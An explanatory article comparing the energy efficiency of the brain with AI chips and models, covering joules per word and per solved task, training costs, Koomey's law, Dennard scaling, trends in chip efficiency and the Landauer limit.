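A chip that imitates neurons one by one is far less efficient than a chip that multiplies matrices. The usual benchmark for such imitation is a model of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, based on data from rats and cats. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) ran it on four Graphcore AI chips, which keep memory beside each processing core (*Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*). The simulation ran a record 22.7 times faster than real tissue and used 13 nanojoules (1.3 × 10^-8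 joules) per synaptic event.

That is about 7.6 × 10^7 events per joule, so the cortex handles 46,000 to 460,000 times as many events per joule. At the same energy per event, simulating a whole human cortex at Lennie's firing rate would take about 700 kilowatts, compared with the 9 watts the cortex uses. The arithmetic of updating the neurons took the smallest share of the running time. The rest was spent collecting spikes, moving them between cores and looking up the synapses each spike reaches.

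*Constructive community race* (2025) reports that the energy per event of emulating this benchmark model has fallen by two orders of magnitude since researchers introduced it in 2014. Results for different machines are hard to rank because they cover different parts of each system. The lowest figure that Schöfmann and colleagues list, 9 nanojoules, covers a single programmable chip without its host computer. Another machine's 48 nanojoules includes external memory and other parts on its circuit boards. Schöfmann and colleagues warn that their own 3.6-fold advantage over that machine comes partly from measuring less of the system.

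### Checking a published ratio

Redoing the division is a useful first check, because neither Sharma's range nor the eight orders of magnitude given by Shastri and colleagues follows exactly from the stated inputs. Asking four questions then reveals most of the remaining problems.

1. Do both sides use the same precision? A supercomputer's 64-bit rating makes the brain look better, and a 4-bit peak makes the chip look better.
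2. Do both sides have the same accounting boundary? The whole brain uses about twice the power of the cortex, and a data centre uses more than twice the power of its AI chips.
3. Are the figures peak or sustained? This applies to brains too, because a synapse's maximum signalling rate can be a thousand times its average.
4. Does the hardware emulate neurons or perform the same function? The energy needed to simulate a synapse is relevant to someone who wants to build a working model of a brain, but it greatly overstates what a computer needs if it can do the same job another way.

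## Comparing brains and AI systems by finished work

AI systems often use no more energy than a brain to finish the same work. A chatbot in a busy data centre uses between 5% and about 100% as much energy per word as the brain of a person talking. AI systems and brains use roughly the same energy on competition mathematics, but a day of work with coding agents can take ten or twenty times as much energy as the programmer's brain uses. The brain is clearly more efficient at learning. One large training run uses as much energy as bringing up more than a thousand people, though millions can then share the trained model.

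### Why a task has no fixed energy price

How much energy a system needs for a task depends on how it represents the problem. In Sandberg's example, a person takes an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, and a 20-watt brain uses 72,000 joules in that time. A processor that draws 100 watts sorts the list in 100 microseconds and uses 0.01 joules, about seven million times less.

A good sorting program makes about 10,000 comparisons on a list that long. If a person made that many in the hour, each would take about a third of a second, during which the cortex handles some 2 × 10^13 synaptic events at Lennie's firing rate. The processor stores each item as a short string of bits and compares two of them in a few operations. Sandberg has no doubt that neurons wired for sorting could also do it quickly, but people think at a higher, more general level and can't use their neural circuitry directly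 to sort the list.

Sandberg expects AI to benefit in the same way, by working on compact representations of a problem instead of imitating neurons. Some useful calculations, such as inverting a large matrix, need numbers from all over a network at once. A computer can do these directly, but neurons receive only local signals and would have to approximate them. Hardware built for one kind of calculation can cut energy use by another one or two orders of magnitude.

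The cortex's 4- to 44-fold lead in operations per joule therefore doesn't determine which system uses less energy on a task. A program that needs a hundredth as many operations as the cortex would use less energy even on today's chips. However, sorting is the kind of work computers do best, and Sandberg grants that biology is more robust and versatile. Nobody knows how far the number of operations can be reduced for other kinds of thinking, so the two systems have to be compared task by task.

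### Six joules per word

Olin-Ammentorp chose language as the test, because people and AI models both produce it. People converse at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses

20 joules per second / 3.33 words per second = 6 joules per word

Most people speak 100 to 300 words a minute, which corresponds to 12 joules per word at the slow end and 4 at the fast end. Olin-Ammentorp took published measurements of 12 language models, running on H100 chips and newer chips of the B200's generation, and assumed two tokens per word. The models used less energy per word than people, and the difference was statistically significant. If anything, the two-token assumption overestimates the models' energy use per word, since *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) uses 0.75 words per token, or about 1.3 tokens per word.

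Newer measurements give similar results. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the energy use of 46 AI models on H100 and B200 chips. Qwen 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, used 0.151 joules per token in ordinary conversation at its most efficient setting. At two tokens per word, that is about 0.3 joules per word, a twentieth of the human figure.

However, the human figure depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. Speech is a poor measure of thought because people also think when they are silent. Litowitz and colleagues cite an average of 16,000 spoken words a day, which take about 80 minutes to say at conversational speed. Dividing the 1.7 million joules the brain uses each day by 16,000 words gives 108 joules per word instead of 6.

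A talking brain also sees, hears and keeps the body upright. Olin-Ammentorp counts the energy for all of this toward the words, because a brain can't switch the other work off. A demanding task adds 5% to the brain's energy use, or 1 watt. Counting just that extra energy gives 0.3 joules per word, the same as Qwen. Estimates for a human word therefore range from 0.3 to 108 joules, depending on what is counted.

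The machine's energy per token also varies with the number of requests sharing the chip. Qwen used 0.151 joules per token with up to 512 requests at once. With a single user, the H100 in the earlier batching example needed 2.1 joules per token, or 4.2 per word, which is close to the brain's 6 joules per word.

The measurements also count only the energy used by the AI chips. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) estimates the energy used by whole servers and their cooling for models with more than 200 billion weights. It puts a typical query at 0.31 watt-hours, or about 1,100 joules, for an answer of around 300 tokens. That is 5 to 7 joules per word, depending on the number of tokens per word. With overheads included, a large model on H100s thus uses about as much energy per word as a person in conversation.

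### Answers that need reasoning

Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The chip uses energy on every token, including reasoning the user may not see. In tests by Chung and colleagues, models that reasoned through graduate-level science questions produced 6,988 tokens on average, compared with 717 for ordinary conversation. Each token also took more energy, because long texts fill the chip's memory and leave room for fewer requests at once. The two effects multiply, so a reasoned answer took 4,625 joules, about 25 times the 184 joules for a conversational one.

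If the visible part of such an answer is 200 words long, each word takes 23 joules, about four times the brain's 6. But a person would also have to think before answering a hard science question, and the 6-joule figure leaves out the energy used for that thinking. A fairer test would give a person and an AI system the same problem and count all the energy each uses to reach a correct answer.

Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, make this comparison possible for mathematics. They measured the energy that chips used while running 86 models with public weights. One test was AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Models that scored above 80% used between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours per correct answer, depending on the model and the hardware.

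Contestants get three hours for 15 problems, and a 20-watt brain uses 60 watt-hours in that time. Someone who solves all 15 uses 4 watt-hours per correct answer, and someone who solves five uses 12. The machine figures cover only the chips. Going by Google's measurements, including the rest of the data centre would multiply them by about 1.7, giving 2.6 to 85 watt-hours per correct answer. The most efficient models therefore use less energy per correct answer than a contestant who solves all 15 problems, and the least efficient use several times more than one who solves five.

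Because of that spread, no single figure describes the energy an AI system needs for a task. Yang and Armour found that, on the same chip, a model scoring 79.5 across seven tests used about a twenty-seventh of the energy of another scoring 77.6. Switching reasoning on multiplied a model's energy use by 3.7 on average, and much of the extra energy added only the last few points. In each size class, at least one model without reasoning came within five points of the top score using a quarter to a sixth of the energy. Token counts are also not a reliable replacement for measuring energy, since two models that generated nearly the same number of tokens differed 23-fold in energy use.

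### Agents and the working day

An AI agent is a model that works through a job in steps, running programs and reading the results. Each step is a new call to the model, which has to process the record of the job so far. One user request can therefore set off dozens of calls. For this reason, Mytton argues in *Energy use of AI inference* that energy per completed task should replace energy per prompt, which is becoming a weak measure.

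Ruf, de Mailly Nesle and Detyniecki (2026) come close to that measure for programming in *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI*. They gave three models about 50 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs in open-source software. A model solves a task if its fix makes the failing tests pass. Dividing the energy per attempt by the success rate gives the energy per solved task, including the energy used in failed attempts.

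| Model | Watt-hours per attempt | Tasks solved | Watt-hours per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.3 | 25% | 9 |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 29 | 81% | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42 | 69% | 60 |

A programmer's brain would use 36 to 60 watt-hours in two to three hours. On these figures, the two stronger models save energy only on faults that would take a programmer longer than that. The small model appears to use the least energy, but it leaves three-quarters of the faults unrepaired for someone else to deal with.

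Ruf and colleagues estimated these figures and call them lower bounds, because the estimates include only the tokens that the model writes, and over 99% of the tokens in these jobs are ones it reads. But their estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 assumes about 24 joules per written token. In measurements listed by Oviedo and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model, used 7.45 watt-hours per answer on B200 chips, or roughly 2.4 joules per token. If Opus is close to that efficient, the figures could be too high, even with reading included.

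*AgentStop* (2026) reports a direct measurement for a much smaller open model that can run on a consumer's computer. The model used 3 watt-hours for each failed attempt on a harder-to-compare set of SWE-bench tasks, and it solved 18.8% of them. If successful attempts took about as much energy as failed ones, the model used about 16 watt-hours per solved task.

Estimates for everyday use are higher and vary more. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) analysed logs of a programmer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He estimated 41 watt-hours for a median session and 1,300 watt-hours for a typical day, with two or three agents running side by side for a few hours. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of heavier use. He estimated about 600 watt-hours for a median session and 3,000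 for an average day, with a plausible daily range of 1,200 to 5,900.

A programmer's brain uses 160 watt-hours over an eight-hour day. Couch's agents used 8 times as much energy, and Hausfather's used 19 times as much. These ratios compare energy use but not efficiency, because nobody measured how much work the agents completed or how long a person would have needed to do it. The token counts in both logs are exact, but converting them to energy relies on outside estimates and on prices.

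The Climate Brink's logs can also be used to estimate the energy per token. In them, 1,138 typed prompts led to about 14,000 calls and 3.2 billion tokens. Of those tokens, 96% were earlier text that the model reread from stored results, which takes far less energy than processing it afresh. With an estimated 170 kilowatt-hours in total, the average is 0.19 joules per token. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that agents need from a few million to a few tens of millions of tokens to do one person's work for a day. At 0.19 joules each, three million tokens take 0.16 kilowatt-hours, about what the brain uses in eight hours, and thirty million take ten times as much.

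Adding agents doesn't always get more work done. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (Astekin, Tun and colleagues, 2026) compared single queries with teams of agents on five software tasks, using six open models. The teams used 6.36 times as much energy on average, but single queries were more accurate on average in four of the five tasks. The teams did better only at finding security flaws.

All these comparisons count a data centre's energy use on one side and only a brain's on the other. A programmer's whole body uses about 100 watts, and the programmer usually needs a computer and a heated room too. Counting more of what a person uses can favour machines by a large factor. *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* reports that AI systems emit 130 to 1,500 times less carbon dioxide equivalent per page than human writers. However, the paper's figures are for emissions,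 not energy, and a writer still eats and heats a home when a machine writes the page.

### Training against upbringing

So far the sums have treated both the brain and the model as already educated. Olin-Ammentorp estimates the energy of human learning from the power of the whole body, about 100 watts, because the whole body may take part in gathering experience. For a person of 25, that gives

100 W × 25 years × 8,766 hours per year = 22 megawatt-hours

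A large training run might take 10^26 operations. At Sharma's 10^12 FLOP/J, it uses

10^26 / 10^12 = 10^14 joules = 28 gigawatt-hours

The training run uses nearly 1,300 times as much energy as the upbringing. Assumptions less favourable to the computer widen the gap. At 4 × 10^11 FLOP/J, the estimate for 16-bit work in a real data centre, the run takes 69 gigawatt-hours. If we also count only the brain's 20 watts for the person, the upbringing takes 4.4 megawatt-hours, and the ratio rises to about 16,000. Litowitz and colleagues likewise say that a leading model's training run may use tens of gigawatt-hours.

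Olin-Ammentorp equates the energy a person uses in 25 years, 22 megawatt-hours, with the energy needed to train a model of 10 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so at 10^12 FLOP/J that energy would train such a model on 1.3 trillion tokens, a reasonable amount for its size.

The machine's largest advantage is that many users share one training run, while each person has to be raised separately. A model that did the work of 1,300 people would have taken no more energy to train than those people took to raise. The training energy of 10^14 joules, spread over 10^15 tokens, comes to 0.1 joules per token, which is less than the chip uses to write one. Litowitz and colleagues report that Google's models together were processing about 10^15 tokens a month by mid-2025.

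Training makes up a larger share of the energy per task when a model has fewer users. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper from the carbon-accounting company Watershed, considers a firm that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model. Training accounts for 32% to 56% of the emissions from that use, depending on how many tokens the model serves in its lifetime. No developer of a leading model discloses that number. If training's share of energy is the same as its share of emissions, including it raises the energy per task by about half at the low end and more than doubles it at the high end.

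The brain appears more efficient partly because the comparison counts only the energy used after birth. Evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, while a model starts from random numbers. A single line of 1,300 ancestors, each living 25 years, would have used as much energy as the training run. That line spans only about 32,000 years, but evolution worked on whole populations for hundreds of millions of years.

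How much of evolution counts as training is debatable. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to specify the strengths of 10^14 synapses. It can specify the brain's general wiring and its rules for learning, but most of the detail has to come from development and experience. In that respect, evolution was more like designing a model than training it. Models also benefit from earlier work, because they learn from text that people spent centuries writing, and the energy those people used isn't counted either.

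People also learn language from far fewer words than language models do. Someone who heard 16,000 words a day, as many as an average person speaks, would hear about 150 million in 25 years. Developers train leading models on several trillion tokens, and one trillion tokens is about 750 billion words, 5,000 times as many as that person would hear. This ratio applies only to language, since children also learn by seeing, touching and trying things out. Machines can learn some narrow skills faster than people. Sandberg noted in 2016 that a program could learn to recognise objects in a week, many months faster than a baby.

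The other human advantage is continuous learning. A person can hear a fact and use it seconds later, consolidate it overnight and build a skill over months. Olin-Ammentorp contrasts this with language models, whose developers usually train them in one long phase and then fix the weights. A model can use new information in its prompt, but retaining it permanently takes more training, and the standard method adjusts all the weights instead of only the relevant ones. A system that has to keep up with a changing world may need this training repeatedly. However, better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given ability, so the energy gap at a fixed level of skill is shrinking.

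### Memory

Olin-Ammentorp estimates the whole brain's memory at 59 to 590 terabytes. The same assumption about storage per synapse, applied to Lennie's count of 3.3 × 10^14 synapses in the cortex, gives about 190 terabytes for the cortex alone. The largest accelerator in the survey has 288 gigabytes of memory, so matching the whole brain's memory would take 200 to 2,000 of them. At around a kilowatt each, they would draw 0.2 to 2 megawatts.

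A few hard drives can hold 59 terabytes, but they are far too slow to supply the weights for every token, and memory that is fast enough is expensive.

Today's models need much less storage. A model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte at 8 bits per weight, or half that at 4 bits, and it can answer questions on more subjects than any one person. So either its weights store information more compactly than synapses do, or they store different things. Synapses have to store the skills of seeing, moving and keeping balance as well as facts, and because the brain loses cells throughout life, it may need to store much of its knowledge more than once.

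The capacity of the synapses is also uncertain. The lowest estimate that Carlsmith collected is a quarter of a bit per synapse, which would give 10^14 synapses a capacity of only 3 terabytes. People may also learn much less than their synapses can hold. Sandberg cites work by the psychologist Thomas Landauer suggesting that people may learn only about a gigabit in a lifetime, or 125 megabytes, which is roughly 1/500,000 of the 59-terabyte figure.

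## Measuring how fast efficiency improves

The number of computations per joule doubled about every 1.6 years from the 1940s to around 2000, and has doubled roughly every two to three years since. AI chips have often improved faster, but much of the extra gain came from changes that engineers can make only once or a few times, such as moving to numbers with fewer bits. Excluding such changes, a fair estimate of the current pace is about 30% a year. Better algorithms reduce the energy an AI system needs for a task, but they don't change how many operations a chip performs per joule.

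### Koomey's law

In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) compared computers ranging from ENIAC, announced in 1946, to machines of 2009. They divided the number of computations each computer could perform in an hour at full load by the kilowatt-hours it used in that hour. Efficiency doubled every 1.57 years, which makes 40 doublings over 63 years, or roughly a trillion-fold gain. The growth was steady. In slides on the same data, Koomey (2010) gives an R² of 0.983, which means that a constant exponential rate accounts for about 98% of the variation.

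*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the energy per operation of 1940s computers at about 100 joules. It fell to microjoules with early personal computers, nanojoules with the Pentium III, and picojoules with AI chips such as Nvidia's P100.

The trend began before the microchip. Efficiency doubled every 1.35 years among the vacuum-tube computers of 1946 to 1958, partly because heat made tubes fail, which gave engineers a strong reason to use less power. They made tubes smaller and ran them on lower currents, which also made the machines faster. Transistors came next, and among computers that went on sale between 1959 and 1961, the best were about a hundred times as efficient as the worst. Progress then slowed for a while. From 1975 to 2009, the efficiency of personal computers doubled every 1.52 years.

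Koomey and colleagues expected this pace to continue, but it had already slowed. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey re-examines the 2011 data and finds that efficiency doubled every 2.6 years after 2000. New figures from the chip maker AMD for 2008 to 2016 matched this slower trend almost exactly. The slowdown did not show up in the original analysis because nine slower years have little effect on a trend fitted to 63 years of data.

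DNV's *Calculating the Potential of Computing Efficiency*, a copy of the article in which Koomey and Sam Naffziger of AMD published the new result, compares a 100-fold gain per decade with a 16-fold gain. Those figures use doubling times rounded to 1.5 and 2.5 years, while 1.57 and 2.6 years give gains of 83-fold and 14-fold.

Koomey and Naffziger also argued that peak efficiency is the wrong measure for most computers, which are idle for most of the day. Efficiency in typical use improved faster than peak efficiency between 2008 and 2016, because engineers cut the power that idle machines waste. Cutting idle power does little for an AI chip that runs around the clock.

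### Dennard scaling and why it ended

For decades, making transistors smaller also made them more efficient. Robert Dennard and colleagues explained why in 1974, and the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) goes through their reasoning. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor of 1.4 and lower the supply voltage by the same factor. Shorter wires have less capacitance, so the energy needed to switch one, C × V², changes by

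(1/1.4) × (1/1.4)² = 1/2.7

With each new generation, the same area held about twice as many transistors (1.4²), and each switched 1.4 times as fast. The chip therefore did about 2.7 times as much switching per second, but each switching event used 1/2.7 of the energy, so total power stayed the same.

Most of that saving came from lowering the voltage, because the energy per switch is proportional to the voltage squared. Chips ran on 5 volts in the late 1980s. Going from 5 volts to 1 cuts the energy per switch 25-fold, while going from 1 volt to 0.7 only halves it.

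The fall in voltages slowed because lower voltages increase leakage. According to an article from the chip-technology company Rambus, Dennard's rules failed once features shrank below 65 nanometres, because leakage current grew exponentially. That was around 2005, although Koomey puts the end of Dennard scaling at about 2000.

If the voltage stays fixed, shrinking transistors 1.4-fold reduces only their capacitance, and efficiency rises by a factor of 1.4 per generation instead of 2.7. Rambus also gives a gain of 40%. A keynote speaker quoted by insideHPC said that the gain in performance per watt had dropped from 2.8 times per generation to about 1.3. With a new generation every two years, a 1.3-fold gain doubles efficiency every 5.3 years. Koomey measured a doubling every 2.6 years, so only about half of the doublings since 2000 came from smaller transistors. The rest came from better design,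 such as replacing one very fast processor with several slower ones.

### The record for AI chips

AI chips arrived after Dennard scaling had ended, yet some studies find that their efficiency has improved at the rate of Koomey's original law. Del Sozzo and colleagues took the fastest Nvidia data-centre chip of each year from 2007 to 2025 and found that 16-bit operations per joule grew 55.4% a year. At that rate, efficiency doubles every 1.57 years, as it did for all computers from 1946 to 2009. Epoch AI found a slower rate for leading AI chips, 40% a year.

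Zheng and colleagues report that energy per operation at 16 bits fell about 31% a year between 2016 and 2024. Each operation therefore took 0.69 times as much energy as the year before, so the number of operations per joule rose by a factor of 1/0.69, or 1.45, which is a 45% gain in efficiency a year. When they instead measured each chip at the lowest precision it supports, energy per operation fell 42% a year, which is a 72% gain.

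Supercomputers have improved more slowly. Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC*, tracked the Green500, a ranking of supercomputers by energy efficiency. The best machine rose from 4.5 billion FLOP/J in late 2013 to 65.39 billion in 2023, a 14.5-fold gain, and efficiency improved little in the most recent lists. Benhari and colleagues conclude that supercomputers have fallen behind Koomey's law. That is true of the original version, a doubling every 1.5 years, which would have given a 100-fold gain. But the actual gain works out to a doubling every 2.6 years, the same rate Koomey found for computers after 2000.

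| Hardware | Period | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computers (Koomey and colleagues) | 1946–2009 | 55% | 1.57 years |
| All computers (Koomey) | After 2000 | 31% | 2.6 years |
| Best supercomputer (Benhari and colleagues) | 2013–2023 | 31% | 2.6 years |
| Leading AI chips, 16-bit (Epoch AI) | To 2024 | 40% | 2.1 years |
| AI chips, 16-bit (Zheng and colleagues) | 2016–2024 | 45% | 1.9 years |
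| AI chips, lowest precision (Zheng and colleagues) | 2016–2024 | 72% | 1.3 years |
| Fastest Nvidia chips, 16-bit (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 2007–2025 | 55% | 1.57 years |

### Why the rates differ

The choice of operation affects the measured rate most. Across all 102 Nvidia data-centre chips that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied, efficiency doubled every 1.39 years for 16-bit arithmetic that skips zeros. For 64-bit arithmetic on chips with few 64-bit circuits, doubling took 5.19 years. Nvidia has been giving more chip space to circuits for short numbers and less to circuits for long ones, such as the 64-bit numbers used in supercomputer rankings.

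Studies also treat new kinds of circuit differently. In 2017, Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in one step. Del Sozzo and colleagues put tensor cores and ordinary circuits in one trend because both compete for the same space on the chip, whereas Epoch AI tracks them separately. This is one reason Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit speed grew 62% a year, while Epoch AI finds 36%. Another reason is that Epoch AI covers many more kinds of chip, including some that few AI developers use. The 62% figure also includes a change of precision, because Del Sozzo and colleagues use 32-bit speeds for the years before 2016, when Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit circuits.

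The measured rate of improvement also depends on the period chosen. According to Zheng and colleagues, 10^12 operations at 16 bits took 14.14 joules on the P100 in 2016, 1.28 on the A100 in 2020 and 0.44 on the B200 in 2024. Efficiency therefore rose 11-fold in the first four years (82% a year) and 2.9-fold in the next four (31% a year). Tensor cores were introduced during the first four years. An average over all eight years hides the slowdown, much as the 63-year average hid the one after 2000.

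Almost all of these trends use peak speeds from data sheets. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* reports that training an AI model typically reaches only 20% to 70% of the peak. The growth rates are still right if that share stays the same from one chip to the next, but it may not, because the memory bandwidth per watt of Nvidia's fastest chips has grown only 19.4% a year, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. The efficiency of work that depends mainly on fetching data, such as running a chatbot for a single user, has therefore improved much more slowly than the trends in peak speed suggest.

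### Splitting a gain into its parts

Nvidia has published its own breakdown of a decade of progress. Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a set of slides by Bill Dally, says that the speed of a single chip at running AI models rose 1,000-fold between 2012 and 2023:

16 (shorter numbers) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2.5 (manufacture) × 2 (skipping zeros) = 1,000

The factor of 16 follows from the long-multiplication rule when numbers are a quarter as long. "Complex instructions" are mostly tensor cores and similar hardware. Manufacturing took transistors from the 28-nanometre generation to the 5-nanometre one in three steps. It contributed a factor of 2.5, and only skipping zeros contributed less. That is a factor of 1.36 per step, in line with the 1.3 to 1.4 that engineers expect without Dennard scaling.

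These figures are for speed, and newer chips also draw more power. The gain in energy efficiency from the P100 at 16 bits to the B200 at 4 bits can be split in a similar way. At 16 bits, the energy used for the same number of operations fell from 14.14 joules on the P100 to 0.44 on the B200, a 32-fold gain in efficiency. The B200 is four times as efficient at 4 bits as at 16, so the total gain is 128-fold in eight years.

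| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 4 | The B200 at 4 bits compared with 16 |
| Tensor cores | 4 | The V100 of 2017 with and without them |
| Manufacture | About 2.5 | Nvidia's figure for a slightly longer period |
| Other design improvements | About 3.2 | What is left of the total |
| All four multiplied | 128 | |

The tensor-core figure comes from Epoch AI's list of chip speeds, in which the V100 performs 1.2 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second with its tensor cores and 3.1 × 10^13 with its ordinary circuits. The tensor cores are about four times faster, and manufacturing and precision can't explain the difference because both speeds are for 16-bit operations on the same chip. On the later H100, the tensor cores are more than seven times faster than the ordinary circuits, so some of the "other" improvements come from better tensor cores.

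Excluding the gains from lower precision and the first tensor cores, efficiency rose eightfold in eight years, or 30% a year, doubling every 2.7 years. This agrees with the rates for supercomputers, for all computers after 2000 and for AI chips since 2020, so 30% is a better guide to the underlying pace than 40% or 55%.

### Which gains can run out

Precision is the clearest case. Chips went from 16 bits to 4 in two halvings, and only two more are possible, to 2 bits and then 1. If each doubles efficiency, as halvings usually have, lower precision can improve efficiency by at most another factor of four. A halving can give more when designers favour the shorter format. Nvidia's B300, for example, runs about three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. But a 1-bit number has only two possible values, and Del Sozzo and colleagues note that shorter numbers reduce accuracy and require extra steps to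 convert data.

The number of zeros in a model limits how much energy a chip can save by skipping them. Tensor cores save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. The first ones performed 64 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle, so the chip no longer had to fetch and interpret an instruction for each. Larger tensor cores use even less instruction energy per operation, but once that energy is a small part of the total, reducing it further saves little.

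Of the ways to improve efficiency, shrinking transistors comes closest to being repeatable, but it now contributes only 10% to 15% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that recent rates of improvement will continue, because so many of the improvements are short-term.

The history of Koomey's law gives some reason for optimism, however, because new one-off gains arrived often enough to sustain the trend for sixty years. The move from tubes to transistors was one such gain, and the switch to CMOS in the 1980s was another. According to the National Research Council, CMOS cut the power needed for a computation more than 30-fold, because its circuits use almost no power except when they switch. A forecaster can reasonably expect more one-off gains, but nobody can say when they will come or how large they will be.

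### Better algorithms

Developers also find ways to reach the same ability with less computation. They can change a model's design, train it on better data or use a large model to teach a small one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train would take 10^25 a year later.

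Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, quotes a somewhat lower figure from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year. His team had estimated 1.68-fold in 2020. Byrnes suspects that the fourfold figure includes some hardware gains as well as algorithmic progress.

Other estimates are much lower. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) used records from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Together with the original GPT-2 model of 2019, the records imply that the computation needed fell by a factor of 1.6 a year, or roughly 30-fold in seven years. Better training data, and better use of it, would raise that factor to about 2.2 a year. Almost all of the speed-up within the contest came from doing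 fewer operations, while running them more efficiently contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

A contest with a small model may miss the most important advances, though. In earlier experiments, Gundlach and colleagues found that some new algorithms save more computation on larger models. On the other hand, some of the contest's tricks probably work only on small models.

Byrnes argues that scale also makes high estimates misleading. Suppose the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved ten times as much computation at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018. A study comparing the two years would then report a tenfold algorithmic gain, even if nobody had invented anything in between. Byrnes, who says he is no expert on the subject, estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, not counting the transformer, total less than tenfold, or about 30%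 a year.

He tests this view on nanochat, a recent program that matches GPT-2 for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. His rough split of the 600-fold saving is

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

The factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. They may also explain why estimates range from 1.3 to 6 a year. An estimate that counts only the learning algorithm will be far lower than one that also counts better data. High-quality data may also help much more on a test of knowledge than on predicting ordinary text.

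### Why algorithmic gains don't belong in FLOP/J

It is tempting to multiply the two kinds of progress and say that AI hardware becomes several times more efficient every year. The two belong in different parts of the calculation:

energy per task = operations per task / operations per joule

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations a task takes, and better chips increase the number of operations per joule. Suppose that a task takes 10^15 operations on hardware that delivers 4 × 10^11 FLOP/J, so it uses 2,500 joules. If a year of progress cuts the operations needed to a third and raises the chip's operations per joule by 40%, the same task uses about 600 joules. The energy per task has fallen by a factor of 4.2, but operations per joule have risen only by a factor of 1.4. The 4.2-fold gain is not comparable with the cortex's synaptic events per joule, because it measures finished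 work and synaptic events are elementary steps.

Forecasters multiply the physical computation that developers use by the gain from better algorithms and call the product effective compute. They use it to estimate how capable a model will be, but it does not measure the efficiency of the machine that runs the model.

Even for energy per task, the multiplication can give the wrong result. Most published rates are for training, and a method that halves the computation needed to train a model may not change the computation needed to run it. The rates also apply to a fixed level of ability, while developers usually use the savings to build a more capable model. Some gains can also be counted as both hardware and algorithmic progress. Byrnes gives the example of a company that buys chips with a new low-precision format and then adapts its training method to use it. The data sheet's figure for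 operations per second already includes the benefit, so counting the adaptation as algorithmic progress would count the same gain twice.

### Rising efficiency and rising energy use

Neither kind of progress has reduced the total energy that computers use. The speed and efficiency of personal computers, for example, both doubled about every 1.5 years, so the power each one drew at full load stayed roughly constant. But Koomey and colleagues estimate that the number in use grew from 2.1 million in 1980 to 1.2 billion in 2008. Laptops and better screens saved some electricity, but far too little to offset that growth.

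AI is growing faster than personal computers did. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power needed to train leading models has been doubling every year, while chips have become about 40% more efficient each year, so the rate of computation in these training runs must be growing about 2.8-fold a year. The power that the largest AI data centre can supply to its computers has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. By the end of 2025, AI data centres worldwide had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

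Efficiency gains can contribute to this growth. *Sustainable Computing* (2022) argues that more efficient machines make computing cheaper, so people buy more of it. Total energy use falls only if demand grows more slowly than efficiency, and that depends on economics as much as on engineering.

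## Finding the ceiling for conventional chips

Conventional chips can probably become about 200 times as efficient as an H100 before their basic design prevents further gains. This estimate is rough, and 40 or 1,000 times is also plausible. The Landauer limit would allow far greater efficiency, because it counts only the heat from erasing information, and chips release nearly all their heat for other reasons. Nobody has measured how many bits the brain erases each second, so we don't know how close it is to its own Landauer limit.

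### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must release heat. The reasoning takes four steps.

1. A memory cell holds a 0 or a 1. To erase it, a circuit sets it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one.
2. The basic laws of physics never turn two different states of an isolated system into the same state. If the cell has half as many possible states as before, its surroundings must have at least twice as many.
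3. Entropy is Boltzmann's constant k times the natural logarithm of the number of possible states, so doubling that number adds k ln 2.
4. Adding entropy to surroundings at temperature T takes an amount of heat equal to T times the entropy added. Erasing one bit therefore releases at least kT ln 2.

At a room temperature of 300 kelvin (27 °C), this comes to

kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^-21 joules

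One joule is therefore enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. The minimum energy per erasure is about a quarter higher for a chip running at 100 °C. Cooling a chip lowers this minimum, but the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the chip saves.

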